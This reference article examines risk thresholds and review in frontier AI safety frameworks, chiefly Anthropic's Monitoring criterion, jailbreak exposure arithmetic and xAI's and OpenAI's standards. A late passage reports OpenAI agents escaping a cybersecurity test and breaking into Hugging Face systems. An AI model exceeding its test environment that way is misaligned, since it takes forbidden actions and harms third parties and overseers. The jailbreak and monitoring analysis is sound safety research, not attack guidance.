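# Prespecified Risk Thresholds and Periodic Review for Deployed AI Systems

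## The commitment and its background

A prespecified risk threshold for a deployed AI system is a level of some measured quantity that the developer sets in advance as the limit of acceptable risk. Periodic review means that the developer checks the measurement against that limit on a schedule for as long as the system stays available. AI companies that commit to these practices do so in voluntary documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first of these in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The clearest commitment to set a threshold and review it is the "Monitoring" criterion in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The policy deals with catastrophic risks, and the fullest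 public record of the criterion in use concerns biological and chemical weapons.

Tests before release are not enough on their own. They cover one model with one set of safeguards, against the attacks testers thought of at the time. After release, attackers try methods that no tester tried and share what works. The developer retrains its filters, adds features and takes on new customers, some of whom reach the model through another company's cloud platform. A safeguard that worked in May can therefore fail in August even if nobody has changed it. Anthropic expected problems like these when it first switched on its stronger protections. It conceded in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its initial implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect" and said that it hoped to debug the system as it went.

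### Jailbreaks, safeguards and uplift

A jailbreak is an input strategy that makes a model give answers its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks work on a single question, but a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a forbidden domain. Anthropic set out to make universal jailbreaks rare. After consulting biosecurity experts, it concluded that making weapons is knowledge-intensive and prone to failure, and that a model would add to the danger mostly by giving repeated help over a long period. A universal jailbreak gives an attacker that kind of help for as long as it keeps working, while a single leaked fact that anyone could look up elsewhere adds little.

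The main barrier is a blocking classifier (Anthropic also calls it a "classifier guard"), a separate model that reads inputs and outputs in real time and stops forbidden content. Testers probe such barriers by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to defeat a system's safeguards.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. Not every jailbreak provides uplift, because some get past the safeguards but leave the model so much less competent that, in Anthropic's judgement, an attacker would be unlikely to gain from them. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of risk.

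### Capability thresholds and operating thresholds

Anthropic defines a capability threshold as a prespecified level of AI capability that, once reached, signals a meaningful rise in risk under existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. Most of the public record concerns the CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

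An operating threshold is a limit on some measured quantity, set in advance, within which a deployed system counts as acceptably safe. Developers use it to check whether the safeguards in place are working, whereas they use a capability threshold to determine when stronger safeguards are needed.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model had reached CBRN-3, but it could not rule this out, so it applied its stronger protections as a precaution. Whether or not the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic still had to find out whether the new protections held up against people trying to break them.

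### The seven criteria of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level has a Security Standard, against theft of the model's weights (the learned parameters that anyone would need in order to run a copy), and a Deployment Standard, against misuse of the running service. A model at CBRN-3 needs both. To satisfy the Deployment Standard in version 2.2, Anthropic must show that its measures are robust to persistent attempts at misuse, under seven criteria:

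1. Threat modeling: Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped the threats, and the routes by which an adversary could turn the deployed system to catastrophic use. It must revise the map as necessary.
2. Defense in depth: the safeguards must form a series of layers, each of which can catch attempts that slipped past earlier ones.
3. Red-teaming: tests must demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to extract, consistently, information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm relative to other available tools.
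4. Rapid remediation: Anthropic must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other compromises promptly enough that the overall system does not meaningfully increase an adversary's ability to cause such harm.
5. Monitoring: Anthropic must settle beforehand what evidence would show acceptable risk, and must define a process for reviewing how the system performs.
6. Trusted users: Anthropic must set criteria for giving vetted users a version with reduced safeguards, and must demonstrate that other controls provide equivalent assurance.
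7. Third-party environments: Anthropic must document how its models meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's platform, where the safeguards may differ.

These criteria depend on one another, as a footnote to the third makes explicit. Anthropic set no pass mark for red-teaming because a principled one would depend on factors such as the quality of its monitoring and how quickly it responds to jailbreaks. This is reasonable up to a point, since a developer that finds and fixes jailbreaks within hours can tolerate more of them than one that takes months. But it means relying much more on rapid remediation and monitoring, which nobody can fully check before release because they concern events that have not yet happened.

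### What the Monitoring criterion requires

The criterion requires Anthropic to "prespecify empirical evidence that would show" that a deployed system is staying inside the "accepted risk range". Anthropic must also set up a process for checking how the system performs, "on a reasonable cadence".

In the commitment, "prespecify" means that the developer chooses what evidence to use before collecting it. "Empirical" rules out a case that rests only on how well the engineers designed the safeguards. "Would show" puts the burden of proof on the developer, who needs positive evidence that the system is within range. A company that collected no data would therefore fail the criterion, even though it would have no sign of trouble. "Accepted risk range" presupposes that somebody has already decided how much risk to tolerate. It also suggests that this amount is above zero, so a single working jailbreak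 need not put the system outside the range.

Anthropic adds that the review process might, for example, monitor responses to jailbreak bounties, which are standing programmes that pay outsiders for reporting working jailbreaks. It could also use historical analysis, which examines stored records with questions or detectors that nobody had at the time, or background monitoring of traffic as it accumulates. The criterion also covers retaining any logs needed for the review.

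None of the examples is compulsory, and Anthropic's choices in May 2025 differed slightly from the list. The Monitoring entry in Anthropic's table of measures lists offline monitoring (analysis of conversations after they happen, with slower and stronger detectors), a bug bounty, and threat intelligence from vendors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Historical analysis has no separate entry. The table lists measures but doesn't specify what results would be acceptable for any of them.

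The criterion also contains no rate, count or duration. The nearest guidance is in the surrounding text, which uses the terms "highly unlikely", "consistently", "greatly increases" and "meaningfully". Two careful people could agree on all of these terms and still disagree about whether a universal jailbreak that worked for a week was tolerable. Anthropic's separate 2025 Safeguards Report gave a figure of 1 day out of 5–10 for how often an effective public jailbreak might be working, but the policy did not require the company to choose that quantity or that level.

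The commitment also sets no interval for review. "Reasonable cadence" could mean weekly or yearly, and the only fixed period nearby is a rule that Anthropic must re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least annually. The policy is more exact about when to test capabilities. A model is due for comprehensive testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic improvement) or after six months of accumulated improvements in technique. That period was three months under version 1.0, and Anthropic's page of policy updates records that the company once finished its evaluations three days late. Anthropic then lengthened the interval, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may well be right, but a fixed deadline lets anyone see when an evaluation is late, and "reasonable cadence" does not.

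Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic's own chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the safeguards meet the standard. If they decide to proceed, they share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, before going ahead. Anthropic makes a general commitment to seek comment from outside experts, and says it will "likely" do so before deciding on high-stakes issues, but no outsider has a vote. The criterion does not require Anthropic to publish the prespecified evidence, although the company promises elsewhere in the policy to release key materials with sensitive details removed.

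### Why the evidence has to come first

Suppose that a developer runs a jailbreak bounty for three months and receives two reports. The safeguards may be strong, or skilled jailbreakers may have found the prize too small. Suppose its offline detectors also flag twice as many conversations as in the previous quarter. Misuse may have doubled, or the detectors may have improved. Both results have a favourable interpretation, and the people interpreting them work for a company that loses customers and revenue if it restricts the product. Even if they are honest, they may choose the favourable interpretation most of the time. If they had written down in advance that more than a certain number of flagged conversations, with the detector held constant, would count as a failure, they could not attribute the excess to a better detector. For much the same reason, medical researchers register the main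 outcome of a trial before they enrol patients.

Prespecification has drawbacks. Until October 2024, Anthropic used prespecified evaluations to judge whether a model was near a capability threshold. It then switched to requiring an affirmative case. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or prove too conservative, and that the company's most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. These problems also apply to deployed systems, perhaps with more force, because attackers adapt to whatever the developer measures. For instance, a threshold on publicly known jailbreaks would miss an attacker who kept a method private. The criterion lacks the usual remedy, which is to allow revisions but require developers to date and explain them, so that outsiders can tell a better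 test from a more convenient one.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

The Monitoring criterion most probably entered the policy with version 2.0, in October 2024. Version 1.0, of September 2023, detailed operational and technical safeguards for ASL-3. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.0 replaced them with overall standards and requirements for meeting them, so that the company could change its methods as its understanding improved. The Monitoring criterion fits that pattern because it requires the company to choose evidence and define a process, and gives tools only as examples. Anthropic's notes on versions 2.1 and 2.2 mention no change to the deployment criteria. Version 2.2 differed from version 2.1 mainly in a footnote about which insiders the Security Standard covers.

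The criterion lasted until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no section on the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, has no Monitoring criterion and no equivalent duty to prespecify evidence about a deployed system. In it, Anthropic explains that it found specific lists of controls too rigid for future levels of capability, and that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a risk threshold. Anthropic also no longer promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will bring the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level. Without that promise, an accepted risk range is hard to prespecify. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for chemical and biological misuse but does not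 guarantee that it will.

Version 3.4 keeps parts of the old arrangement. Anthropic undertakes to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, and to keep using red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to assess the threat of jailbreaks. It must also track and report noteworthy departures from the practices it describes in its periodic Risk Reports. The commitment on classifiers sets a fixed minimum, but only relative to earlier classifiers. If attackers improve and the classifiers do not, Anthropic could meet this commitment while the risk increased. GovAI's analysts nonetheless judged the rewrite better, on balance, than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. They thought its net effect would depend on how Anthropic implemented it and how other companies reacted.

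Anthropic still states some tests in advance, though only for its own projects. In February 2026 it set a goal, archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic said at the outset that a report would compare the two sets of findings in aggregate. It declared the goal complete in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison measures how well Anthropic finds holes in its safeguards, but does not limit how many holes the company would accept in a publicly deployed model or how long they could stay open.

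## From accepted risk to a measurable threshold

A developer cannot observe catastrophic risk directly, because the catastrophe has not happened. To set an operating threshold, it has to pick something it can observe and work out how that relates to the harm it has decided to tolerate. For misuse, the relation is a product of four terms:

expected extra harm per year = N × p × u × h

N is the number of people who try each year to use the system for a catastrophic attack, p is the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, u is the resulting uplift in that person's chance of success, and h is the harm from a successful attack.

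Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people attempt an attack each year, that the model's help adds one percentage point to each attacker's chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Without safeguards, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. A developer willing to tolerate 100 would have to keep p, the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, at or below 10%. If 100 people attempt an attack each year, the limit on p falls to 1%. The threshold for safeguards therefore depends on the number of attempts, how much the model raises their chance of success, and the deaths per successful attack, none of which is a property of the safeguards.

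### Which terms a developer can observe

p is the only quantity that a running service provides much evidence about. A developer can record the jailbreaks it learns of and how long each kept working.

It has much less information about N. Monitoring may flag a conversation, but the user could be a student, a hobbyist testing the filter or a real attacker. Governments hold some of the missing information. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while the authorities have intelligence on how many malicious actors exist and what they want.

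Researchers can estimate u in trials, though not from live use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says these uplift studies are the most common way to quantify chemical and biological capability, presumably because nobody has reliable risk estimates for rare catastrophes. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's protections met its own standard, describes one such trial. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it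 had an extra day because of technical problems. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model as much as this one did.

Estimates of u also go out of date. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide a biological attack into stages that must all succeed. As long as the practical stages remain very hard, even a lot of help with reading and planning raises the overall chance of success only slightly. They warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are making the practical stages easier, so this conclusion needs regular checking.

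The harm term, h, is a hypothetical casualty count. Anterola and colleagues use a three-term version of the formula (attempts, probability of success and harm per success) and find that none of the three is observable in biology. Cybercrime happens often enough that analysts can correct bad estimates against data, but in biology they have no outcomes to test a model against. Expert estimates can therefore become more precise without anyone learning whether they are right. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a numerical limit for biological risk.

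### Anthropic's qualitative standard

Anthropic had taken much the same view in May 2025. It wrote that the possibility of AI helping people to make and use such weapons was "not yet empirically established", and that it was not feasible to estimate the chance of catastrophe or the expected damage with confidence. It adopted what it called a largely qualitative interpretation of the Deployment Standard, which required it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone obtain and use these weapons, and then put "significant obstacles" on those paths.

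Anthropic argued that this had always been the standard's purpose. When it made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company had promised to end that. It rejected as disproportionate stricter interpretations that would have required it to guard against every conceivable path or stop every attempt. It also pointed out that a policy's rules on rapid remediation and monitoring imply that some defences are expected to fail.

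Anthropic counted only the harm that AI adds to what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers take account of the risk they expect from competitors' systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed baseline helps avoid this problem because it excludes competitors' newer systems.

The interpretation is defensible, but "significant obstacles" describes how much harder an attack has become, not how much risk remains. Raising the work of finding a jailbreak from minutes to days is a large improvement. Whether it is enough depends on N, u and h, which Anthropic had just said it could not quantify. Anthropic also published its interpretation in the same document that reported it had met the standard, so nobody outside the company could compare the safeguards with a test set in advance. The company still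 describes the overall risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

### One day out of five to ten

The Safeguards Report contains one figure that Anthropic could later compare with what happened. Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". That puts the expected exposure fraction, the share of days on which at least one such jailbreak works, at no more than 10% to 20%.

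A universal jailbreak counts only if it is publicly known and highly effective. It is publicly known if someone can readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak", and highly effective if the model's answers remain detailed and accurate enough to give an attacker real help. Anthropic acknowledged that effectiveness is a matter of degree and that it is often unclear whether a particular jailbreak meets this condition. The company added in a footnote that if the classifiers go down and the model answers harmful questions as a result, it will treat the outage as similar to a period with a working universal jailbreak, though worse.

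Anthropic gave several reasons for its optimism. Testers had found very few such jailbreaks, and all of them seemed to weaken the model's answers. The classifiers block only a narrow range of topics, and legitimate users can apply for an exemption, so most people have little reason to try to bypass them. The company also expected to notice public jailbreaks and fix them quickly, and thought each fix would help against later attacks.

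The figure is an expectation rather than a strict limit. If jailbreaks turned out to be available "far more frequently", Anthropic thought it very likely that it would notice and "consider costly remediations". It did not define "far more", promise any remedy, or specify the period over which to take the average.

It also covers only one of seven routes that Anthropic listed. An attacker might instead find a private jailbreak, buy one, exploit a trusted user's exemption, steal the model's weights, use a stolen copy that someone else had released, or ask questions that look harmless. Anthropic judged each of these unlikely but gave no figures. In the formula, the exposure fraction is a proxy for one part of p. It would not change if the number of attackers doubled, or if a new model gave twice the uplift, so a constant 20% permits more expected harm as models improve.

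### How many jailbreaks the figure allows

Anthropic published no formula linking its figure to the number of jailbreaks or the speed of repair. The model below is original to this reference and deliberately simple. Suppose new jailbreaks of the relevant kind appear randomly and independently, at an average rate of r per day. Each stays open for an average of T days, which is the time Anthropic takes to notice the jailbreak plus the remediation time (from learning of it to closing it).

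At a typical moment, the average number of open jailbreaks is r × T. If they arrive at random, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent events fall together by chance. Under that distribution, the probability that none is open is exp(−rT). The exposure fraction is the probability that at least one is open:

exposure fraction = 1 − exp(−rT)

To keep the fraction below a limit f, the average gap between new jailbreaks must be longer than T ÷ −ln(1 − f). The divisor is about 0.223 for a limit of 20% and 0.105 for a limit of 10%.

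| Average time open (T) | Average gap needed to stay under 20% | Average gap needed to stay under 10% | Average unbroken spell of exposure at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.5 days | 9.5 days | 1 day |
| 5 days | 22 days | 47 days | 6 days |
| 10 days | 45 days | 95 days | 11 days |
| 30 days | 134 days | 285 days | 34 days |

If T is five days, Anthropic could allow one new jailbreak every 22 days and stay under 20%, or one every 47 days and stay under 10%. If T is 30 days, those intervals rise to 134 and 285 days, respectively. Anthropic said it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks to months to fix. These estimates exclude the time it takes to notice a jailbreak.

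T is an average, so one slow repair can outweigh many quick ones. Nine jailbreaks in a year that each last two days account for 18 days of exposure. If a tenth lasts 60 days, the total rises to 78 days, or 21% of the year if none of them overlap. The median repair time would still be two days, so a developer that reported only the median would be accurate but would hide the 60-day exposure.

The last column of the table matters more for Anthropic's own account of the danger. Every row has an exposure fraction of 20%, but exposure comes in spells of about a day in the first row and about a month in the last. If attackers need weeks of sustained help, the service in the last row is much more dangerous. A limit on the fraction alone doesn't distinguish between the two services, so a good operating threshold would also limit the longest unbroken spell of exposure.

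The independence assumption is also doubtful. When someone publishes a new technique, others soon produce variants. The resulting jailbreaks overlap, which makes the exposure fraction lower than the formula predicts for the same r and T, but they may also leave the system vulnerable for longer continuous periods.

The result also depends on how time is counted. The formula gives the share of time during which a jailbreak works. If a developer instead counts every 24-hour day on which one worked at any point, the exponent becomes −r(T + 1). This raises 20% to 36% for jailbreaks that last a day but makes almost no difference for those that last 30 days. Anthropic's phrase "1 day out of 5–10" fits either rule, so a developer that hasn't chosen a rule in advance could pick one after seeing the data.

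Outsiders can check part of the exposure fraction, which is an advantage over most measures of risk. Anyone can search for public jailbreaks and record when they appear. Showing that a jailbreak is highly effective is harder, because the tester must ask the model forbidden questions and compare its answers with those of an unguarded version. Usually only the developer can do that, and only the developer knows exactly when a fix took effect.

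### If brief help is enough

The argument for tolerating some exposure depends on Anthropic's view that a person without expertise would need repeated help, which the company estimated at dozens of queries over weeks if not months. Such an attacker loses a lot if a jailbreak stops working after a few days. But Anthropic's published evidence does not include a test of how much people gain from intermittent help, and someone who saved up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked might lose less than the company supposed.

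Anthropic also considered that someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out over a longer period without further help. It said it could not confidently judge how likely this was. It provisionally excluded such cases from its main analysis because it thought that anyone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice.

If that judgement is wrong, the exposure fraction is the wrong quantity to limit. An attacker who needs only one session can wait for a jailbreak to appear. In the model above, the chance that at least one is open during a wait of w days is 1 − exp(−r(T + w)). If jailbreaks last five days on average and the system just meets the 20% limit, an attacker who waits up to 30 days has a 79% chance of finding one open. At the 10% limit, the chance is still 52%. Under either limit, it approaches 100% as the wait grows.

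Anthropic maintained that its safeguards would still reduce risk considerably in this case, because the classifiers aim to block short requests too and most jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse, but it conceded that this was harder to be sure of. If an attacker needed only brief help, protection would depend mainly on how much a jailbreak degrades the answers, and much less on how quickly it is fixed. A developer that took this threat seriously would need a threshold for the quality of jailbroken answers, because the exposure fraction only classifies them as effective or not.

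### Working back from a tolerated risk

Anthropic started with the safeguards and said how well it expected them to work. A more principled method is to start with the harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Developers would first define a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They would then model how harm could come about to find the capabilities at which risk would exceed the limit and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Koessler and colleagues had capability thresholds in mind, but the same reasoning could produce a limit on p.

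Risk thresholds in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. They add that AI's benefits may not be comparable to those of any of these industries, so a developer could not simply copy one of their thresholds.

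Righetti (2025) makes the most detailed attempt to supply the missing estimates for biology in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report about individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He estimates how many people have various levels of training, what share could do the laboratory work, would be stopped, and would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. Before any safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

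Comparing these estimates with the survey shows that the choice of limit strongly affects which safeguards are adequate. On Righetti's central figures, AI adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that might kill millions. Safeguards would have to cut that addition about 9,000-fold to bring it below one in a million. If risk falls in proportion to exposure, an exposure fraction of 10% to 20% cuts it by a factor of five to ten. The comparison is crude because Righetti's scenario is hypothetical and does not describe any particular Claude model, and because Anthropic expected the poor quality of jailbroken answers to reduce risk further. Even so, adjusting for these factors would not easily close so large a gap. A developer that adopted the survey's loosest limit and believed Righetti's estimate could not accept exposure on one day in ten.

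The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths with AI assistance runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and reached broadly similar medians, but they had read his draft first, which may have anchored them. Some reviewers' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. The reviewers' uncertainty also grew along the chain of estimates, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to about a factor of 1,000 for expected deaths. The difference between one day in five and one day in ten is only a factor of two, which is very small compared with this uncertainty.

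Righetti published an interactive version of his model, so outsiders can rerun this arithmetic, but they can't check the inputs against events. A company could therefore choose inputs that suit it, and Koessler and colleagues note that a fixed risk threshold gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest having different assessors estimate different stages, so that no one can control the total. Regulators might have to produce their own estimates. Koessler and colleagues think that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. This seems right, given how wide Righetti's intervals are.

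### Measuring the effort an attack takes

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) keeps the tolerated level of harm but bases more of the calculation on measurement. It describes a hypothetical developer that pays skilled testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how much time each tester spends per fulfilled request, adds time for the accounts it would have banned, and uses the total to estimate how long an attacker would need to evade the safeguards.

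An uplift model then estimates risk from the time needed to evade the safeguards. Experts estimate how many attempts people make each year, how much damage a success would do, how the chance of success grows with time spent, and how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards reduce risk by slowing people down, so that some give up. Suppose someone needs answers to 60 requests and can use three answers a day. With an unguarded AI model, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards 60 times adds 40 days, the same progress takes 60 days, and anyone who would give up after a month doesn't finish. The developer adds up the risk from everyone who might try, subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model, and compares the difference with its limit.

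This method also helps a developer decide how quickly to act. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that removed all protection. With their example settings, risk took three months to rise above the limit, because attackers needed time to make progress. A developer that corrected the problem within one month of noticing the danger would therefore stay within its limit, if it noticed soon enough. This rule restricts how long any one failure may last, which the exposure fraction does not do.

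The numbers are illustrative. The authors call the one-month period arbitrary and the model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, though a developer could make all of them cautious. One assumption is that nobody succeeds without spending at least two weeks on the attempt. The method therefore has much the same weakness as Anthropic's figure, and the authors accept that it is hard to justify where a few requests would be enough or harm could follow quickly.

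It is at least partly easier to check than a pure risk estimate. An independent body with the same access could repeat the testing and see whether its own testers took as long. It could also check that the original testers were better at the task than likely attackers and had no financial interest in a favourable result, both of which Clymer and colleagues require. The number of attempts and the damage per success would still come from expert judgement, so the final figure would still be subject to Righetti's uncertainty. But a developer could use the measured effort alone as an early warning. If skilled testers needed 40 days last quarter and need four now, the safeguards have got worse, regardless of how many attackers there are.

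### Pairing risk with control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that developers set thresholds in pairs. A key risk indicator measures a source of danger, usually what the model can do, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another, or the developer must stop development until it does. The tolerated risk and the level of capability together determine the required level of control. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a cybersecurity test requires a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

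For a deployed model, Campos and colleagues suggest counting jailbroken interactions each month. The exposure fraction could be used instead, and pairing would correct one of its faults by shrinking the permitted fraction as models became more capable. The monthly count is harder to interpret because it includes harmless experiments and depends on how good the detector is.

The proposal assumes that someone can calculate how much control a given level of capability requires. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is still difficult, and they rely on structured expert surveys to make the estimates. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerated risk through a democratic process, with developers setting their own only when no regulator has done so. Independent auditors could check both indicators without knowing how many attackers exist or how many people an attack would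 kill, so they could confirm that a developer had kept to its pair of thresholds. But they would need the disputed risk estimates to judge whether the pair was strict enough.

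## Thresholds set by other developers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published numerical pass marks in August 2025 and dropped them ten months later. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI (2025) repeated both limits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025. The version in force since 30 June 2026 contains neither.

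xAI (2026) commits to judging each risk against acceptance criteria, with a margin of safety, before a public release. The company considers the scale and probability of harm, consults a set of risk tiers and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It does not publish where any tier begins. If a risk is unacceptable, xAI promises not to proceed, though it may limit some features to trusted users, add controls or repeat the assessment. It also mentions automatic alerts for "threshold breaches", so it presumably still uses numbers internally.

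xAI promises to gather information after release on whether the risk "could be determined to not be acceptable". Under this wording, a developer that collected little information would have little reason to act. Anthropic's Monitoring criterion instead required evidence that the system was within range.

### What a 5% answer rate shows

Suppose that a model answers 5% of restricted questions, just at xAI's old limit, and that every attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. The chance of at least one answer is therefore 64%:

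1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

At xAI's limit, the chance of getting at least one answer in 100 attempts is above 99%. To keep that chance below 5% over 20 attempts, a developer would need an answer rate of about 0.26%, roughly one-twentieth of xAI's limit.

Real attempts are not independent, so 64% can be too high or too low. Suppose the model always answers one restricted question in 20 and never answers the others. The benchmark still shows 5%, but repeating a refused question never works. Now suppose the attacker learns from each refusal, so that the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt. The chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts is then 96%. A developer that bans accounts after a few suspicious questions might stop this attacker early, but the benchmark would not measure that either.

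An attacker also usually needs more than one answer. If a plan requires 30 answers and the answer rate stays at 5%, the attacker needs about 600 attempts on average, which gives the developer many opportunities to notice. Someone with a universal jailbreak might need little more than 30 attempts. A low answer rate therefore offers some protection against repeated guessing, but it is very weak evidence of protection against someone who has found a technique that works.

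Whether the testers use jailbreaks therefore matters a lot, but xAI did not specify this when it set the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tests whether single-turn jailbreak templates produce answers that the model would otherwise have refused. It also reports that Grok 4.20 refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. But the test covers a weaker attacker than one who learns from each attempt, because a template does not adapt after a refusal and a single turn does not allow a longer conversation.

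The answer rate also weights every question equally, so a model that answers the most dangerous 4% of the questions passes, while one that answers the least dangerous 6% fails.

### A limit that xAI explained away

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter about AI companies' safety practices, soon criticised the honesty limit in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). It argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims that its developer did not intend. It also criticised xAI's explanation of a MASK result for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI had written that the result raised no serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, but the framework contained no exception for coding models. AI Lab Watch added that xAI had not disclosed whether it met the 1-in-20 limit.

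xAI's word "maintaining" suggests that both limits were supposed to hold after release as well as before. But the company attached no specific consequence to missing either of them, and Grok Code Fast 1 shows how easily it could make an exception.

### OpenAI's qualitative standard

OpenAI uses capability thresholds to decide which models need safeguards, and a qualitative standard to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. Its *Preparedness Framework v2* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI gives no number for the risk that may remain.

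OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced this version, promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critique, describes the new structure as more sensible than the old one but objects that the safeguards sections generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

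OpenAI presents its evidence in safeguards reports. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these reports describe the protections in place, assess how well they work and inform the decision to deploy. The company planned to publish them with each new model. Readers can judge whether the argument is persuasive, but only once the model is released, and they have no previously set passing standard to compare it with.

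AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws. It has sections on accepting risk and on risk tiers, but OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

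A larger revision became likely that summer, after OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised to change the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August. It also described a much more exact rule for its own research. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

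This rule sets a time limit and a response, and the activity stops if the teams remain unsure. However, OpenAI introduced it for training and testing its own models, so it does not limit how long a jailbreak may work in a public product.

The High and Critical capability thresholds were still in use in the autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI applied the same levels to Astra's successors in November.

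At the end of that month, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), reports that OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The first condition for crossing a threshold would be that developers show they can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. The proposal includes a measure of capability but leaves the required level of control to judgement.

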